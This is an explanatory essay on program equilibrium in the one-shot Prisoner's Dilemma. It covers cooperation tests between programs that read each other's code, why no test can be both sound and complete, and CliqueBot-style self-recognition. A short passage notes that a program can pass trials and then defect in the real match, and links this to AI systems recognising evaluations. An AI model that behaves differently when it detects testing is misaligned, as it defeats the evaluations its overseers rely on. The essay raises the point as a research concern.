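# Testing whether an opponent program will cooperate: why every test errs, and which error to accept

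## The game, the test and its two possible errors

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story of prisoners facing sentences. Computer scientists and economists also study a version in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before moving. To cooperate with some opponents and defect against others, a program needs a test of whether its opponent will cooperate. The test can err by accepting a program that defects or by rejecting one that cooperates.

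### The one-shot game

The game has one round. Each player picks C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs include anything a player might care about, such as reputation. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

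Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 3 (the temptation to defect), R = 2 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 0 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = −1 (the sucker's payoff). Authors choose different numbers, but any that satisfy T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the opponent plays C, a player gets 3 from D and 2 from C. If the opponent plays D, the player gets 0 from D and −1 from C. D is better by 1 in both cases, so it is the better choice whatever the player believes about the opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, D gives 3q on average and C gives 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. D therefore strictly dominates C. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing its own action alone.

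Defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 3. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperative AI whom Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviewed, describes the game in just these terms: each player either raises its own payoff by 1 or raises the other's by 3. (Subtracting 1 from every total gives the table above.)

Handing the choice to a program changes nothing as long as the code stays hidden. Oesterheld's example is a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates, which is the same as playing C to an opponent that cannot see the code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Suppose that each player can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent and plays any action the player chooses. Then, leaving randomisation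 aside, the game between programs has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player whose program cooperates can replace it with a lookalike that defects. The opponent's response stays the same, and the player gains 1. Cooperation therefore requires code that reveals something about what a program will do.

### Programs that read each other

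In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code and outputs an action. X(Y) is the action program X plays after reading program Y. The outcome of a game between X and Y is the pair (X(Y), Y(X)), and the table gives the payoffs.

The idea dates from the 1980s. Binmore (1988), in *Modeling Rational Players*, explored what it would take to treat rational players as computing machines. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text such as a program. Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two rational players in the same position will reason alike and so choose alike, and should therefore both choose C. Howard assumed that the players know each other's algorithms,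 rather than that they know each other to be rational. Just before the article went to print, Howard found that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984.

Tennenholtz (2004) later formally defined and named the setting in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with the formal treatment. Oesterheld thinks researchers reinvented the concept about three times.

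A match has a result only if both programs halt. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Howard proposed a limit on time or on program steps, because two programs that each simulate the other would otherwise run forever. A program that halts with an action on every input is called total. Tennenholtz also allowed programs to output a probability of cooperating, which makes the payoffs averages.

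The two simplest total programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always plays C and DefectBot always plays D. When they meet, CooperateBot gets −1 and DefectBot gets 3.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium because no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects. Two CooperateBots are not, because a player who switches to DefectBot earns 3 instead of 2.

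Readable code also allows equilibria in which both sides cooperate. Suppose a deterministic program X plays C against its own copy, so that two copies earn 2 each. A player who submits another program Y can improve on 2 only by earning 3, which requires X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. So two copies of X are in equilibrium exactly when no program exploits X. The first known example, which Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz each found, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz went on to prove that program equilibria can produce any pair of payoffs that some pair of actions (randomised or not) yields, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In this game, that floor is 0.

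### How a program can refer to its own text

To work out what Y plays against X, X needs its own source code as well as Y's. A program cannot store a full copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself.

Quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, gets around this. Howard gives a version in plain English. The algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To rebuild its complete text, it writes out the quoted passage twice, first without quotation marks and then with them. This reproduces both parts without the quotation having to contain itself.

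Howard also printed a working program in BASIC. It has 18 working lines, then 18 data lines that store their text, then an END statement. It goes through the stored text twice, adding the word DATA in front of each line the second time, and compares the result line by line with the program it reads.

The method is general because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that for any computation we want a program to perform on its own source code, some program performs it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, write their players as formulas of arithmetic and rely on the corresponding theorem of logic, the diagonal lemma. Others provide the source code directly. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword for a program's own text, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative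 institution designs*, give every program a correct copy of its own source code.

### Sound tests and complete tests

A cooperation test is the part of X that reads Y and returns a verdict. X plays C if Y passes and D if Y fails. The test is sound if it never passes an opponent that defects against X:

for every Y, if X(Y) = C then Y(X) = C.

It is complete if it passes every opponent that cooperates with X:

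for every Y, if Y(X) = C then X(Y) = C.

A false acceptance violates soundness, and a false rejection violates completeness. Barasz and colleagues call a program "unexploitable" if its test is sound. Critch and colleagues draw the same contrast between a program that no opponent exploits and a program that never exploits an opponent.

| | The verdict is right | The verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
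| **Opponent plays C** | X accepts; both earn 2 | False rejection: X earns 3, the opponent −1 |
| **Opponent plays D** | X rejects; both earn 0 | False acceptance: X earns −1, the opponent 3 |

Either property alone is trivial to get. CooperateBot's test is complete because it passes every opponent, and DefectBot's is sound because it passes none. A test with both properties would make X(Y) equal Y(X) for every Y, which no total program can achieve.

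The condition for equilibrium between two copies of X is that no program exploits X, which is the same as soundness. Completeness is not required, so a program could reject every cooperator except its own copy and still be in equilibrium with that copy.

Logicians also use "sound" and "complete" to describe proof systems. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that holds in every model of its axioms. When a test works by searching for proofs, a sound proof system may guarantee that the test is complete rather than sound. DUPOC(k), a program of Critch and colleagues, defects unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, every opponent that DUPOC(k) accepts does cooperate, so the test is sound too. Their CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof within the same limit that its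 opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, every opponent that CUPOD(k) rejects does defect, so the test is complete.

Software analysts also use "sound" in two senses, confusingly. Most call a bug-finding tool sound if it misses no faulty program, which matches the definition above if defection is the fault. Some call a tool sound if all its alarms are genuine, which is completeness if the alarm is a rejection.

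### Two kinds of rejected cooperator

A false rejection benefits the program that makes it only if the opponent cooperates regardless, in which case D earns the program 1 more than C would. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives an example with an earlier version of DUPOC(k). If k is too small for even the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, the program finds no proof and defects. CooperateBot still cooperates, so the program earns 3 and CooperateBot earns −1.

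Many opponents are conditional cooperators, whose move depends on what they conclude about the tester. Suppose Y cooperates only with programs that it expects to cooperate. If X rejects Y, then Y reads X's code, works out that X will defect, and defects as well. Both earn 0, whereas both would have earned 2 if X had accepted Y. This self-fulfilling rejection is easy to overlook because it appears in the table among the right verdicts, since X rejected Y and Y did defect. Neither soundness nor completeness rules it out. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and its test is complete, yet Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of it defect against each other once k is large.

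Critch observes that two copies of the proof-searching program also defect against each other when k is too small. If no proof fits within k characters, each copy defects against everybody. Neither would have cooperated even if the other had accepted it, so the rejection is not self-fulfilling. The rejection is self-fulfilling if k leaves room for the short proof about CooperateBot but not for the longer proof that two copies cooperate. Each copy would then cooperate with a program if it could prove that the program cooperates, and the two copies lose 2 each because their search is too short.

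The phrase "would have cooperated" is complicated because X would have to be a different program to accept Y, and Y would then be reading different code. A claim that a rejection was self-fulfilling is therefore about an altered version of X, and is only as clear as the alteration. Almost any alteration will do if Y responds to what X does, but if Y compares text character by character, the alteration itself may make Y defect.

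### Conduct in the match and general disposition

Soundness and completeness concern only the move that Y plays against X, and Y may play differently against other programs. Howard points out that one can write two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other and cooperate, while neither recognises its own copy. P then cooperates with Q but defects against another P.

X could instead test whether Y is generally cooperative, for instance by checking how Y behaves towards third parties. Even if the test is right about Y's general disposition, it can wrongly predict what Y will do against X. If Y cooperates with every opponent except X, it would pass the test, and X would get −1 for cooperating.

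The opposite case is CooperateBot, which cooperates with X and also with DefectBot. Rejecting it is a false rejection by the definitions above, but some designers want to reject it anyway. Barasz and colleagues regard cooperation with CooperateBot as a waste, since D would earn 3 against it. They constructed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against DefectBot. They also quote Binmore's similar view that rational play should include the capacity to exploit an opponent's bad play. A false rejection can be either a failure to recognise a cooperator or a deliberate choice to exploit one, and the payoffs of the match are the same in both cases.

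## Why no test is right about every opponent

No total program can be right about every opponent. For any total program X, somebody can write an opponent that computes X's move and makes the opposite one, so X either cooperates with a defector or defects against a cooperator. This argument works even when every program halts. Rice's theorem also limits program analysis, but it depends on opponents that might run forever, which many versions of the program game exclude. Testing whether an opponent is cooperative in general is harder still, because some programs cooperate with everyone even though the tester's proof system cannot prove that they do.

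### The contrary program

Let X be any total program that uses no randomness. The contrary program for X, called Y below, contains a copy of X's code and uses quining to obtain its own full text. It then does two things:

1. It runs X on Y's text and notes the action, X(Y).
2. It plays D if that action was C, and C if it was D.

The first step ends because X halts on every input, and the second is a single instruction, so Y halts too. When the two programs meet, X reads Y's text and plays X(Y). Y has computed the same action and plays the opposite one. If X(Y) = C, X has accepted a defector, and if X(Y) = D, X has rejected a cooperator. X's test therefore cannot be both sound and complete.

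The design of X determines which error it makes. A sound test never accepts a defector, so it must reject its contrary program, which then cooperates. A complete test never rejects a cooperator, so it must accept its contrary program, which then defects. DUPOC(k) makes the first error because it is sound, and CUPOD(k) makes the second because it is complete.

A test with neither property can err in both directions. Suppose X cooperates unless the opponent's text contains the words "play D". A contrary program that carries X's code in plain form contains those words, because X's code does. X rejects the program, and the program cooperates. Another contrary program could scramble every mention of D, including those in X's code, and unscramble them only when it runs. X doesn't find the words, so X cooperates and the program defects.

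Y never looks at its opponent's code. It does the same calculation in every match and so plays the same action against everyone, which means it behaves exactly like either CooperateBot or DefectBot. X can go wrong even against behaviour this simple. Every sound total program therefore defects against some program that cooperates unconditionally, and every complete total program cooperates with some program that defects unconditionally.

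A sound program loses nothing by this error, because Y would cooperate anyway, but a complete program earns −1 where a correct verdict would have earned it 0.

Nakayama proved a similar result about programs that recognise a whole family of related programs, unlike Howard's program, which recognises only its exact copy. For any such program, there is another program that sacrifices itself to its opponent. The contrary program of a sound test sacrifices itself in this way, because it plays C against a program that plays D.

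### Attempts to repair the test

Making X check for contrary programs and reverse its verdict when it finds one doesn't solve the problem, because the changed test is a different program, X′, which has a contrary program of its own. Listing the known contrary programs as exceptions fails for the same reason. The list would also never be complete, since adding a comment line to Y gives another contrary program.

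Philosophers discussed the same repair, reversing the prediction, in a debate about whether people are predictable. Michael Scriven argued in 1964 that it is impossible in principle to predict the choice of someone who is determined to avoid prediction and can repeat the predictor's calculation. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, rejected that conclusion but agreed that reversing the prediction doesn't help. If the predictor makes a prediction at all, it must settle on a final one, however many times it reverses itself, and the avoider can calculate that final prediction and do the opposite.

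Randomness helps only a little. Suppose X tosses at most some fixed number of coins and cooperates with Y with probability p. Y can go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate p exactly, and play D if p is at least 1/2 and C otherwise. X accepts a defector with probability p in the first case and rejects a cooperator with probability 1 − p in the second, so it errs at least half the time in both. A program that ignores its opponent and tosses a fair coin errs exactly half the time against any opponent with a fixed move.

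The contrary program above works against one particular X. A more general program could read any opponent Z, run Z with the general program's text as input, and play the opposite of the result. This single program makes every total program err, but it is not total itself, because two copies of it would run each other forever. No total program can play the opposite of every total opponent, because against a copy of itself it would have to play the opposite of its own action.

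Lewis and Richardson make the corresponding distinction about people. They accept that for any predictor there could be somebody who escapes it, but they deny that one person could escape every possible predictor. That person would have to delay choosing until they had repeated the predictor's calculation, however long it took. If the predictor could take just as long, the two might never stop calculating.

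### Whether the opponent can afford to run X

Y cannot move until it has finished running X, so the argument works only if Y has enough computing time. Lewis and Richardson based their reply to Scriven on this point, because he had assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both do enough calculation to finish, given how much the other could do. They call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it. If the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, the predictor succeeds because the avoider never learns the prediction. If the predictor cannot finish, it can only guess.

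The premise is false for two programs that work by running each other. X takes longer than Y if it gets its verdict by running Y to the end, and Y takes longer than X if it gets its move by running X to the end. These cannot both be true, so at least one program must stop short or never finish. A total X has to stop short and issue some verdict, which is a guess in Lewis and Richardson's terms.

If the rules allow X's opponents at most T steps but allow X many times more, X can run any opponent to the end, see its move and copy it. This test is sound and complete for every opponent the rules permit. The rules exclude X's contrary program because it would need more than T steps.

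Howard describes a tournament like this, in which "superior" programs run on a fast computer and "inferior" ones on a slow computer. A superior program can always forecast an inferior program's move and copy it, a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT. An inferior program facing this strategy does best by cooperating, since the result can only be mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

The advantage disappears when faster programs enter. Howard also considers tournaments where programs must halt eventually but have no common deadline. For every program in such a tournament, some other program can forecast its moves, and no "godlike" program is superior to all the rest.

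Suppose all players have the same T steps. If X finishes early, a contrary program has time to run it. If X uses nearly all its steps, the contrary program may not have enough time to run it, but X won't have enough time to run opponents that use all of theirs.

A test can still err when no opponent has time to run it. Howard's program, which cooperates only with its exact copy, rejects CooperateBot, which cooperates without computing anything. An opponent's author doesn't have to run X either, and can instead prove that X will reject a certain cooperative program, then submit that program. Duclaux and colleagues also use proofs to determine the outcomes of matches between proof-searching programs, because the searches are finite but far too long to run.

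### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property concerns what programs do if any two programs that behave identically on every input either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. To decide a property, an algorithm must halt with the right answer when given the text of any program.

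For a fixed X, "Y cooperates with X" is such a property. CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. "Y is identical to X, character for character" is not such a property, because it concerns Y's text. An algorithm can easily decide it.

The result for cooperation also follows directly from the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine M ever halts on a given input w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this question correctly in every case. If some algorithm H did, somebody could write a program that runs H on the program's own text, loops forever if H answers "it halts", and halts if H answers "it runs forever". H would be wrong about this program, which is a contrary program with halting and looping in place of C and D.

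To connect this with cooperation, take any M and w and write the following opponent:

1. Ignore the other player's code and run M on w.
2. If that run ends, play C.

If M halts on w, this program cooperates with X and everyone else. If M runs forever, the program never moves, so it does not cooperate. An algorithm that could decide from the text whether an opponent cooperates with X could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether M halts on w, one would write the opponent for M and w and give its text to the algorithm.

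This proof rules out more algorithms than the contrary program does, but it assumes more about the opponents. It covers every algorithm, even one that no player uses to choose its move and no opponent reacts to. But it works only if the game allows programs that may never halt, because it relies on the fact that no algorithm can always tell a very slow cooperator from a program that will never move.

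### Waiting for the opponent's move

A test can check whether Y cooperates with X by running Y on X and waiting for the output. If Y cooperates, the run eventually ends with C, but if Y never halts, the test runs forever. Logicians call a property semi-decidable if some procedure confirms it in finite time whenever it holds, even though the procedure may run forever when the property doesn't hold. "Y cooperates with X" and "Y defects against X" are both semi-decidable.

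This is of little use to a player that must move, because as long as the run goes on, Y may be about to cooperate or may never stop. No general method can calculate a safe waiting time from Y's text. If one existed, we could solve the halting problem by running any machine for that long and concluding that it never halts if it hasn't halted by then.

Howard suggests a program that runs its opponent for at most N steps, copies the opponent's action if the run finishes, and otherwise plays D. The program always halts, and its test is sound because it plays C only if the opponent played C in the run. But it rejects every cooperator that takes more than N steps, such as a CooperateBot that first counts to a large number.

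If two players run each other without a limit, neither ever moves, because X starts by running Y, which starts by running X, and so on. Barasz and colleagues give this regress as the reason simulation fails for two such players.

Howard's limit of N steps ends the regress, but two copies of the program then defect against each other. Each copy runs the other, so to finish within N steps it would have to complete a run as long as its own and still have steps left over, which is impossible. Both copies therefore run out of time and play D. The rejection is self-fulfilling, since each copy would have played C if it had seen the other play C in time.

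### The referee and the player

Suppose the game admits only programs that halt, as Tennenholtz's does. Duclaux and colleagues require the set of programs to be "mutually halting", meaning that every program in the set halts with an action when it reads any program in the set, including itself.

An outside referee can then determine the outcome of any match by running Y on X and X on Y and noting each action. Both runs end, so the referee is always right. Rice's theorem does not apply, because its proof relies on programs that might run forever, which the rules exclude.

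Excluding programs that run forever does not exclude the contrary program, which halts whenever X does. It can be written in any game whose rules let a program run X's code as a subroutine, with the program's own text as input. In such a game, every total X errs on some opponent, even though a referee could predict the result of that match.

The referee's verdict has no effect on the match, but X's verdict is X's move, and Y can calculate it and respond. If X tried to imitate the referee by running Y to the end, Y would run X, which would run Y again. X would never halt, which the rules forbid.

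A similar argument shows that the referee's method cannot itself be a program in the game. Suppose some admissible program R could compute what any admissible program plays against any other. Then someone could write a program that uses R to predict its own action against its opponent and plays the opposite, which is a contradiction. So if every program in a language halts, and programs can use each other as subroutines and refer to their own text, no program in the language can run all the others.

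### Testing an opponent's general disposition

The simplest test of Y's general disposition checks whether Y cooperates with every opponent. Even if Y always halts, running it cannot confirm this, because there are infinitely many possible opponents. Running it can only disprove it, by finding an opponent against which Y defects.

No other method can confirm it in every case. Take any machine M and input w, and write a program that does the following:

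1. Count the characters in the opponent's code, and call the number n.
2. Run M on w for n steps.
3. Play D if M has halted by then, and C otherwise.

This program always halts. If M never halts on w, the program cooperates with everyone. If M halts after t steps, the program cooperates only with opponents shorter than t characters. A procedure that could confirm "cooperates with everyone" whenever it was true could therefore confirm that M never halts on w. Running M on w confirms that it halts if it does, so running M and the procedure in parallel would solve the halting problem. "Cooperates with everyone" is therefore not semi-decidable, even for programs that always halt.

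The construction also shows how an opponent can pass trials. If X tests Y against a thousand short programs, Y may cooperate with all of them and defect only against longer ones. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in such black-box testing, where the tester sees only how a program behaves on certain inputs, the program's author can change its behaviour on all other inputs without detection. Testing therefore deters exploitation only if the program cannot distinguish the real match from a trial. They add that evaluators of AI systems have the same concern when a system can recognise that it is being evaluated.

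X can read Y's code as well as run it, so it could search for a proof that Y cooperates with everyone. This search fails for some programs that do cooperate with everyone. Let S be the proof system that X uses, and assume that S is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic. Let G be a program that reads an opponent n characters long and checks whether any string of up to n characters is a proof of a contradiction in S. G defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

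G always halts, because it has only finitely many strings to check. It also always cooperates, because S is consistent and so contains no contradiction to find. But S cannot prove that G always cooperates. Since programs can be arbitrarily long, that statement amounts to saying that no proof in S, however long, ends in a contradiction, which means that S is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

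For each particular opponent, S can prove that G cooperates with it, but S cannot prove the general statement that covers them all. Against an opponent of 500 characters, for example, G checks a finite list of strings, and S can verify the result for every string on the list. As Duclaux and colleagues note, S proves for each fixed n that it has no contradiction of length n or less. A test that checks only what G will do in the present match could therefore accept G, if its proof budget allows a long enough search, while a test that requires a proof of universal cooperation must reject it.

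A stronger proof system has the same problem with a different opponent. If X adds the axiom that S is consistent, the new system proves that G always cooperates. But someone can write a new version of G that looks for contradictions in the new system. Barasz and colleagues use a series of such systems. The first is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and each later one adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent.

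When players are formulas that need not correspond to programs that halt, even a single match may be beyond proof. It is easy to write two such players whose match no system in the tower can decide. PA also cannot prove that it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof would mean proving PA consistent. The next system up can prove this.

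Some tests of disposition avoid these difficulties by checking a narrower property, such as whether Y defects in a single match against DefectBot. If Y always halts, X can find this out by running Y on DefectBot's code.

### How much the impossibility rules out

Every total test errs on some opponent, and on infinitely many if one counts copies of the contrary program with different comments. This does not mean that a test will meet such opponents often. Most programmers have no reason to write an opponent that reverses X's verdict by cooperating only when X defects. Barasz and colleagues say that one should not expect certain odd opponents to arise naturally, such as a program that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, but that they have no formal version of this reasoning.

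How often a test errs depends on the other programs in the game. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every match among eight programs with large proof budgets. DUPOC(k) rejects three of the eight although they cooperate with it, and two of those results depend on an assumption about an open question in logic. CUPOD(k) accepts one defector and makes no other error, though it and its copy defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues chose the eight programs, so these counts don't show how often either test would err in another population.

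A designer can also limit the opponents a test has to judge. If they all run within a known time and X has much more time, X can judge them all correctly. Alternatively, X can require each opponent to supply a proof that it will cooperate. X then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. This test is sound if the proof system is, but it rejects cooperators that don't supply a proof.

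Even a program whose test was right about every opponent would not earn the most possible against each of them. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an opponent that cooperates with every program except one, X. X can judge this opponent correctly, defect and earn 0, while any other program would earn at least 2. They compare this obstacle to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and by Canning. Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) also showed that players who know each other's algorithms can act rationally if the games are solvable and their opponents are rational too.

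## Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest sound test that allows any cooperation accepts only exact copies of the program running it. A program that uses this test never loses to a defector, and two copies cooperate in equilibrium. But it defects against every other cooperator, even a version of itself that differs by one space. Programmers can widen the test to accept a list of programs or a family of near-copies, but they still have to coordinate beforehand.

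### How CliqueBot works

Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it. In the code below, `my_text` is CliqueBot's own source code, which it gets by quining or from a keyword in the language.

```
CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

The test always halts because it compares two finite texts. It never runs the opponent, so it returns a result even if the opponent would run forever.

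The test is also sound. If CliqueBot plays C against Y, then Y has the same text as CliqueBot and receives the same input, so Y makes the same comparison and plays C too. This assumes only that the same text with the same input always produces the same action.

Two CliqueBots earn 2 each and are in program equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else meets D and earns at most 0.

CliqueBot checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own. Rice's theorem doesn't limit this test, because the test concerns the opponent's text rather than its behaviour. CliqueBot also doesn't have to predict arbitrary opponents, since its author knows how it behaves against an exact copy and it treats any program with different text as a defector.

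Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, added a program of this kind to the game as a third strategy. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the row player earns:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium here, and so are two CliqueBots. But of the three strategies, only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with another strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it. CliqueBots that enter a population of DefectBots do as well as the residents in most matches and better when they meet each other. DefectBots that enter a population of CliqueBots earn 0, while the residents earn 2 from each other.

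### How Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz used it

Howard called the program MIRROR and imagined entering several copies of it in a tournament where every player meets every other player once. Players can recognise an opponent's program but not an individual they have met before. With five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13. (Howard's payoffs give 1 for mutual defection. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine matches, while a MIRROR gets 1 from five matches and 2 from the other four.)

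Howard offered this as a one-shot counterpart to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played each other many times and the most successful strategy, TIT-FOR-TAT, began by cooperating and then copied the opponent's last move. One of Axelrod's contestants, J. Graaskamp, had also entered a program that tried to recognise its twin, using the first 56 moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so MIRROR uses the text. If everyone submits MIRROR, every match ends in cooperation and no small group of invaders can exploit the population. Howard thought this gave a clear meaning to Rapoport's argument that similar players should cooperate.

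LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues write in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee's version was a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical study of computable functions, while Howard's was a BASIC program.

Tennenholtz wrote the test as "IF P1 = P2", where P1 and P2 are the texts the two players submitted. The test compares these texts directly, so the program doesn't need to contain a copy of its own code. Tennenholtz's example is two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use.

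Tennenholtz then extended the comparison to games with any number of players to prove his general result about program equilibrium payoffs. Every player submits the same text, which states what each player should do if all the texts match and how the others should punish any player who submits a different one. Each copy looks up which player it is acting for and compares the other players' texts with its own. If one differs, the copy carries out its share of the punishment; otherwise it plays its part in the agreed outcome. A player who deviates alone can then get no more than it could secure against hostile opponents, so it gains nothing by deviating if the agreed outcome gives it at least that much.

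### What one extra space does

Howard saw that there are many self-recognising programs. Anyone can add spaces to a line of the BASIC program and make the same change in the stored copy. The new program recognises itself but not the original, so the two defect against each other and earn 0 each. Renaming a variable or translating the program into another language has the same effect. As LaVictoire and colleagues point out, Howard's program and McAfee's would have defected against each other even on a machine that could run both.

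In the logical version of the game, players read each other's Gödel numbers. A formula's number depends on the numbering scheme, so two CliqueBots that use different schemes defect against each other.

CliqueBot correctly rejects an altered copy of itself, because the altered copy does defect. Changing CliqueBot's code to accept the altered copy wouldn't help, because the altered copy cooperates only with its own text and would reject the changed code too. The two players can cooperate only if one submits the other's exact text.

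The result is different if someone carelessly adds a space to a working line of Howard's program but leaves the stored copy unchanged. The edited program still reconstructs the original text, so it accepts the original and plays C. The extra space makes the original play D, so the edited program earns −1 and the original earns 3. The edited program is one of the self-sacrificing programs that Nakayama proved exist, because it behaves exactly like the original towards every opponent, yet the original rejects it. This mistake cannot happen in a language with a keyword for a program's own text, because the keyword always refers to the edited version.

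Barasz and colleagues object that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Suppose a hundred CliqueBots each play all the others once. If they all have the same text, each scores 198. If they form ten cliques of ten, each cooperates with only nine others and scores 18. If every text is different, they all score 0, as a hundred DefectBots would. The stability that keeps DefectBots out of an established clique also keeps out slightly different CliqueBots, even though those CliqueBots would cooperate among themselves.

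*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of a person from another community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Howard had already remarked that people, too, sometimes cooperate only within their own group, even when other groups are only slightly different. He thought that finding a way to cooperate more widely without becoming open to exploitation was a real problem.

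### Adding a list of approved programs

CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable programs, including ones that work quite differently from it, and cooperate with any opponent on the list. In one of Howard's examples, a slow program stores the listing of a fast program that plays TAT-FOR-TAT, which means copying the moves it forecasts. The slow program cooperates with the fast one and with a copy of itself, and defects against all others.

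The test stays sound only if every program on the list cooperates with the version of CliqueBot that carries the list. CooperateBot does, but the original CliqueBot does not. Suppose ListBot, an extended version of CliqueBot, has the original CliqueBot's text on its list. ListBot plays C against CliqueBot, but CliqueBot plays D because ListBot's text differs from its own. Anyone can therefore exploit ListBot by submitting CliqueBot.

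Updating a list can cause the same problem. Suppose X and Z list each other, and X's author then adds a third program to X's list. This changes X's text, so Z no longer recognises X, while X continues to cooperate with Z.

Two programs cannot list each other by storing each other's complete texts, because each would have to be longer than the other. They can instead use a form of quining, in which both store the same passage and use it to reconstruct each other's text. Such a pair has to be designed together. One example is Howard's programs P and Q, which recognise each other but not themselves.

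LaVictoire and colleagues stress that two programs can cooperate in this way only if their programmers anticipated each other. Barasz and colleagues call the arrangement brittle and opaque, because people do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the match and the program only looks up the result. The program rejects even an unconditional cooperator if nobody thought to list it.

### Ignoring layout and other irrelevant differences

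Another repair is to remove irrelevant differences before comparing. A program could delete comments and extra spaces from its own source code and its opponent's, rename the variables in each in order of appearance, and cooperate if the results match. Copies that differ only in these ways then accept each other, and the comparison still always halts.

The test is sound only if the clean-up never hides a difference in behaviour. If the clean-up renames every word in order of appearance, including the names of the two actions, the test would treat "play C" and "play D" as the same instruction, and an opponent could exploit it by submitting a copy with C and D swapped. Deleting all spaces is also risky in a language such as Python, where indentation determines which instructions depend on a condition.

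The clean-up rules are part of the program's text. If two authors choose different rules, their programs differ in more than layout and so reject each other.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ in everything else, and could keep records of earlier games as long as the subroutine didn't use those records to choose a move. This also answers the objection that two identical programs are one individual, with no game between them.

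But an opponent could include the right subroutine as a decoy and use another one to defect. Howard discusses a similar weakness in biology, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others who have it. Mutants with the label but not the helpfulness can exploit the helpers. Comparing complete programs avoids this problem because the label is then the program itself. Comparing subroutines avoids it only if the rules guarantee that the subroutine being compared depends on no outside code and is the one that runs. The tournament could ensure that it runs by calling it directly, for instance.

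Nakayama gives a more general version of this kind of repair. A program's descendants are versions of it with redundant instructions added, which change the text but not the behaviour. With two redundant instructions to choose from, a program has 2ⁿ descendants with n additions. Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor (a program counts as its own ancestor). The "kin-recognition player" cooperates only with its kin.

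An algorithm can decide kinship under three assumptions:

- An algorithm can recognise the descendants of any given program.
- A descendant's code number is never smaller than its ancestor's.
- If two families overlap, one contains the other.

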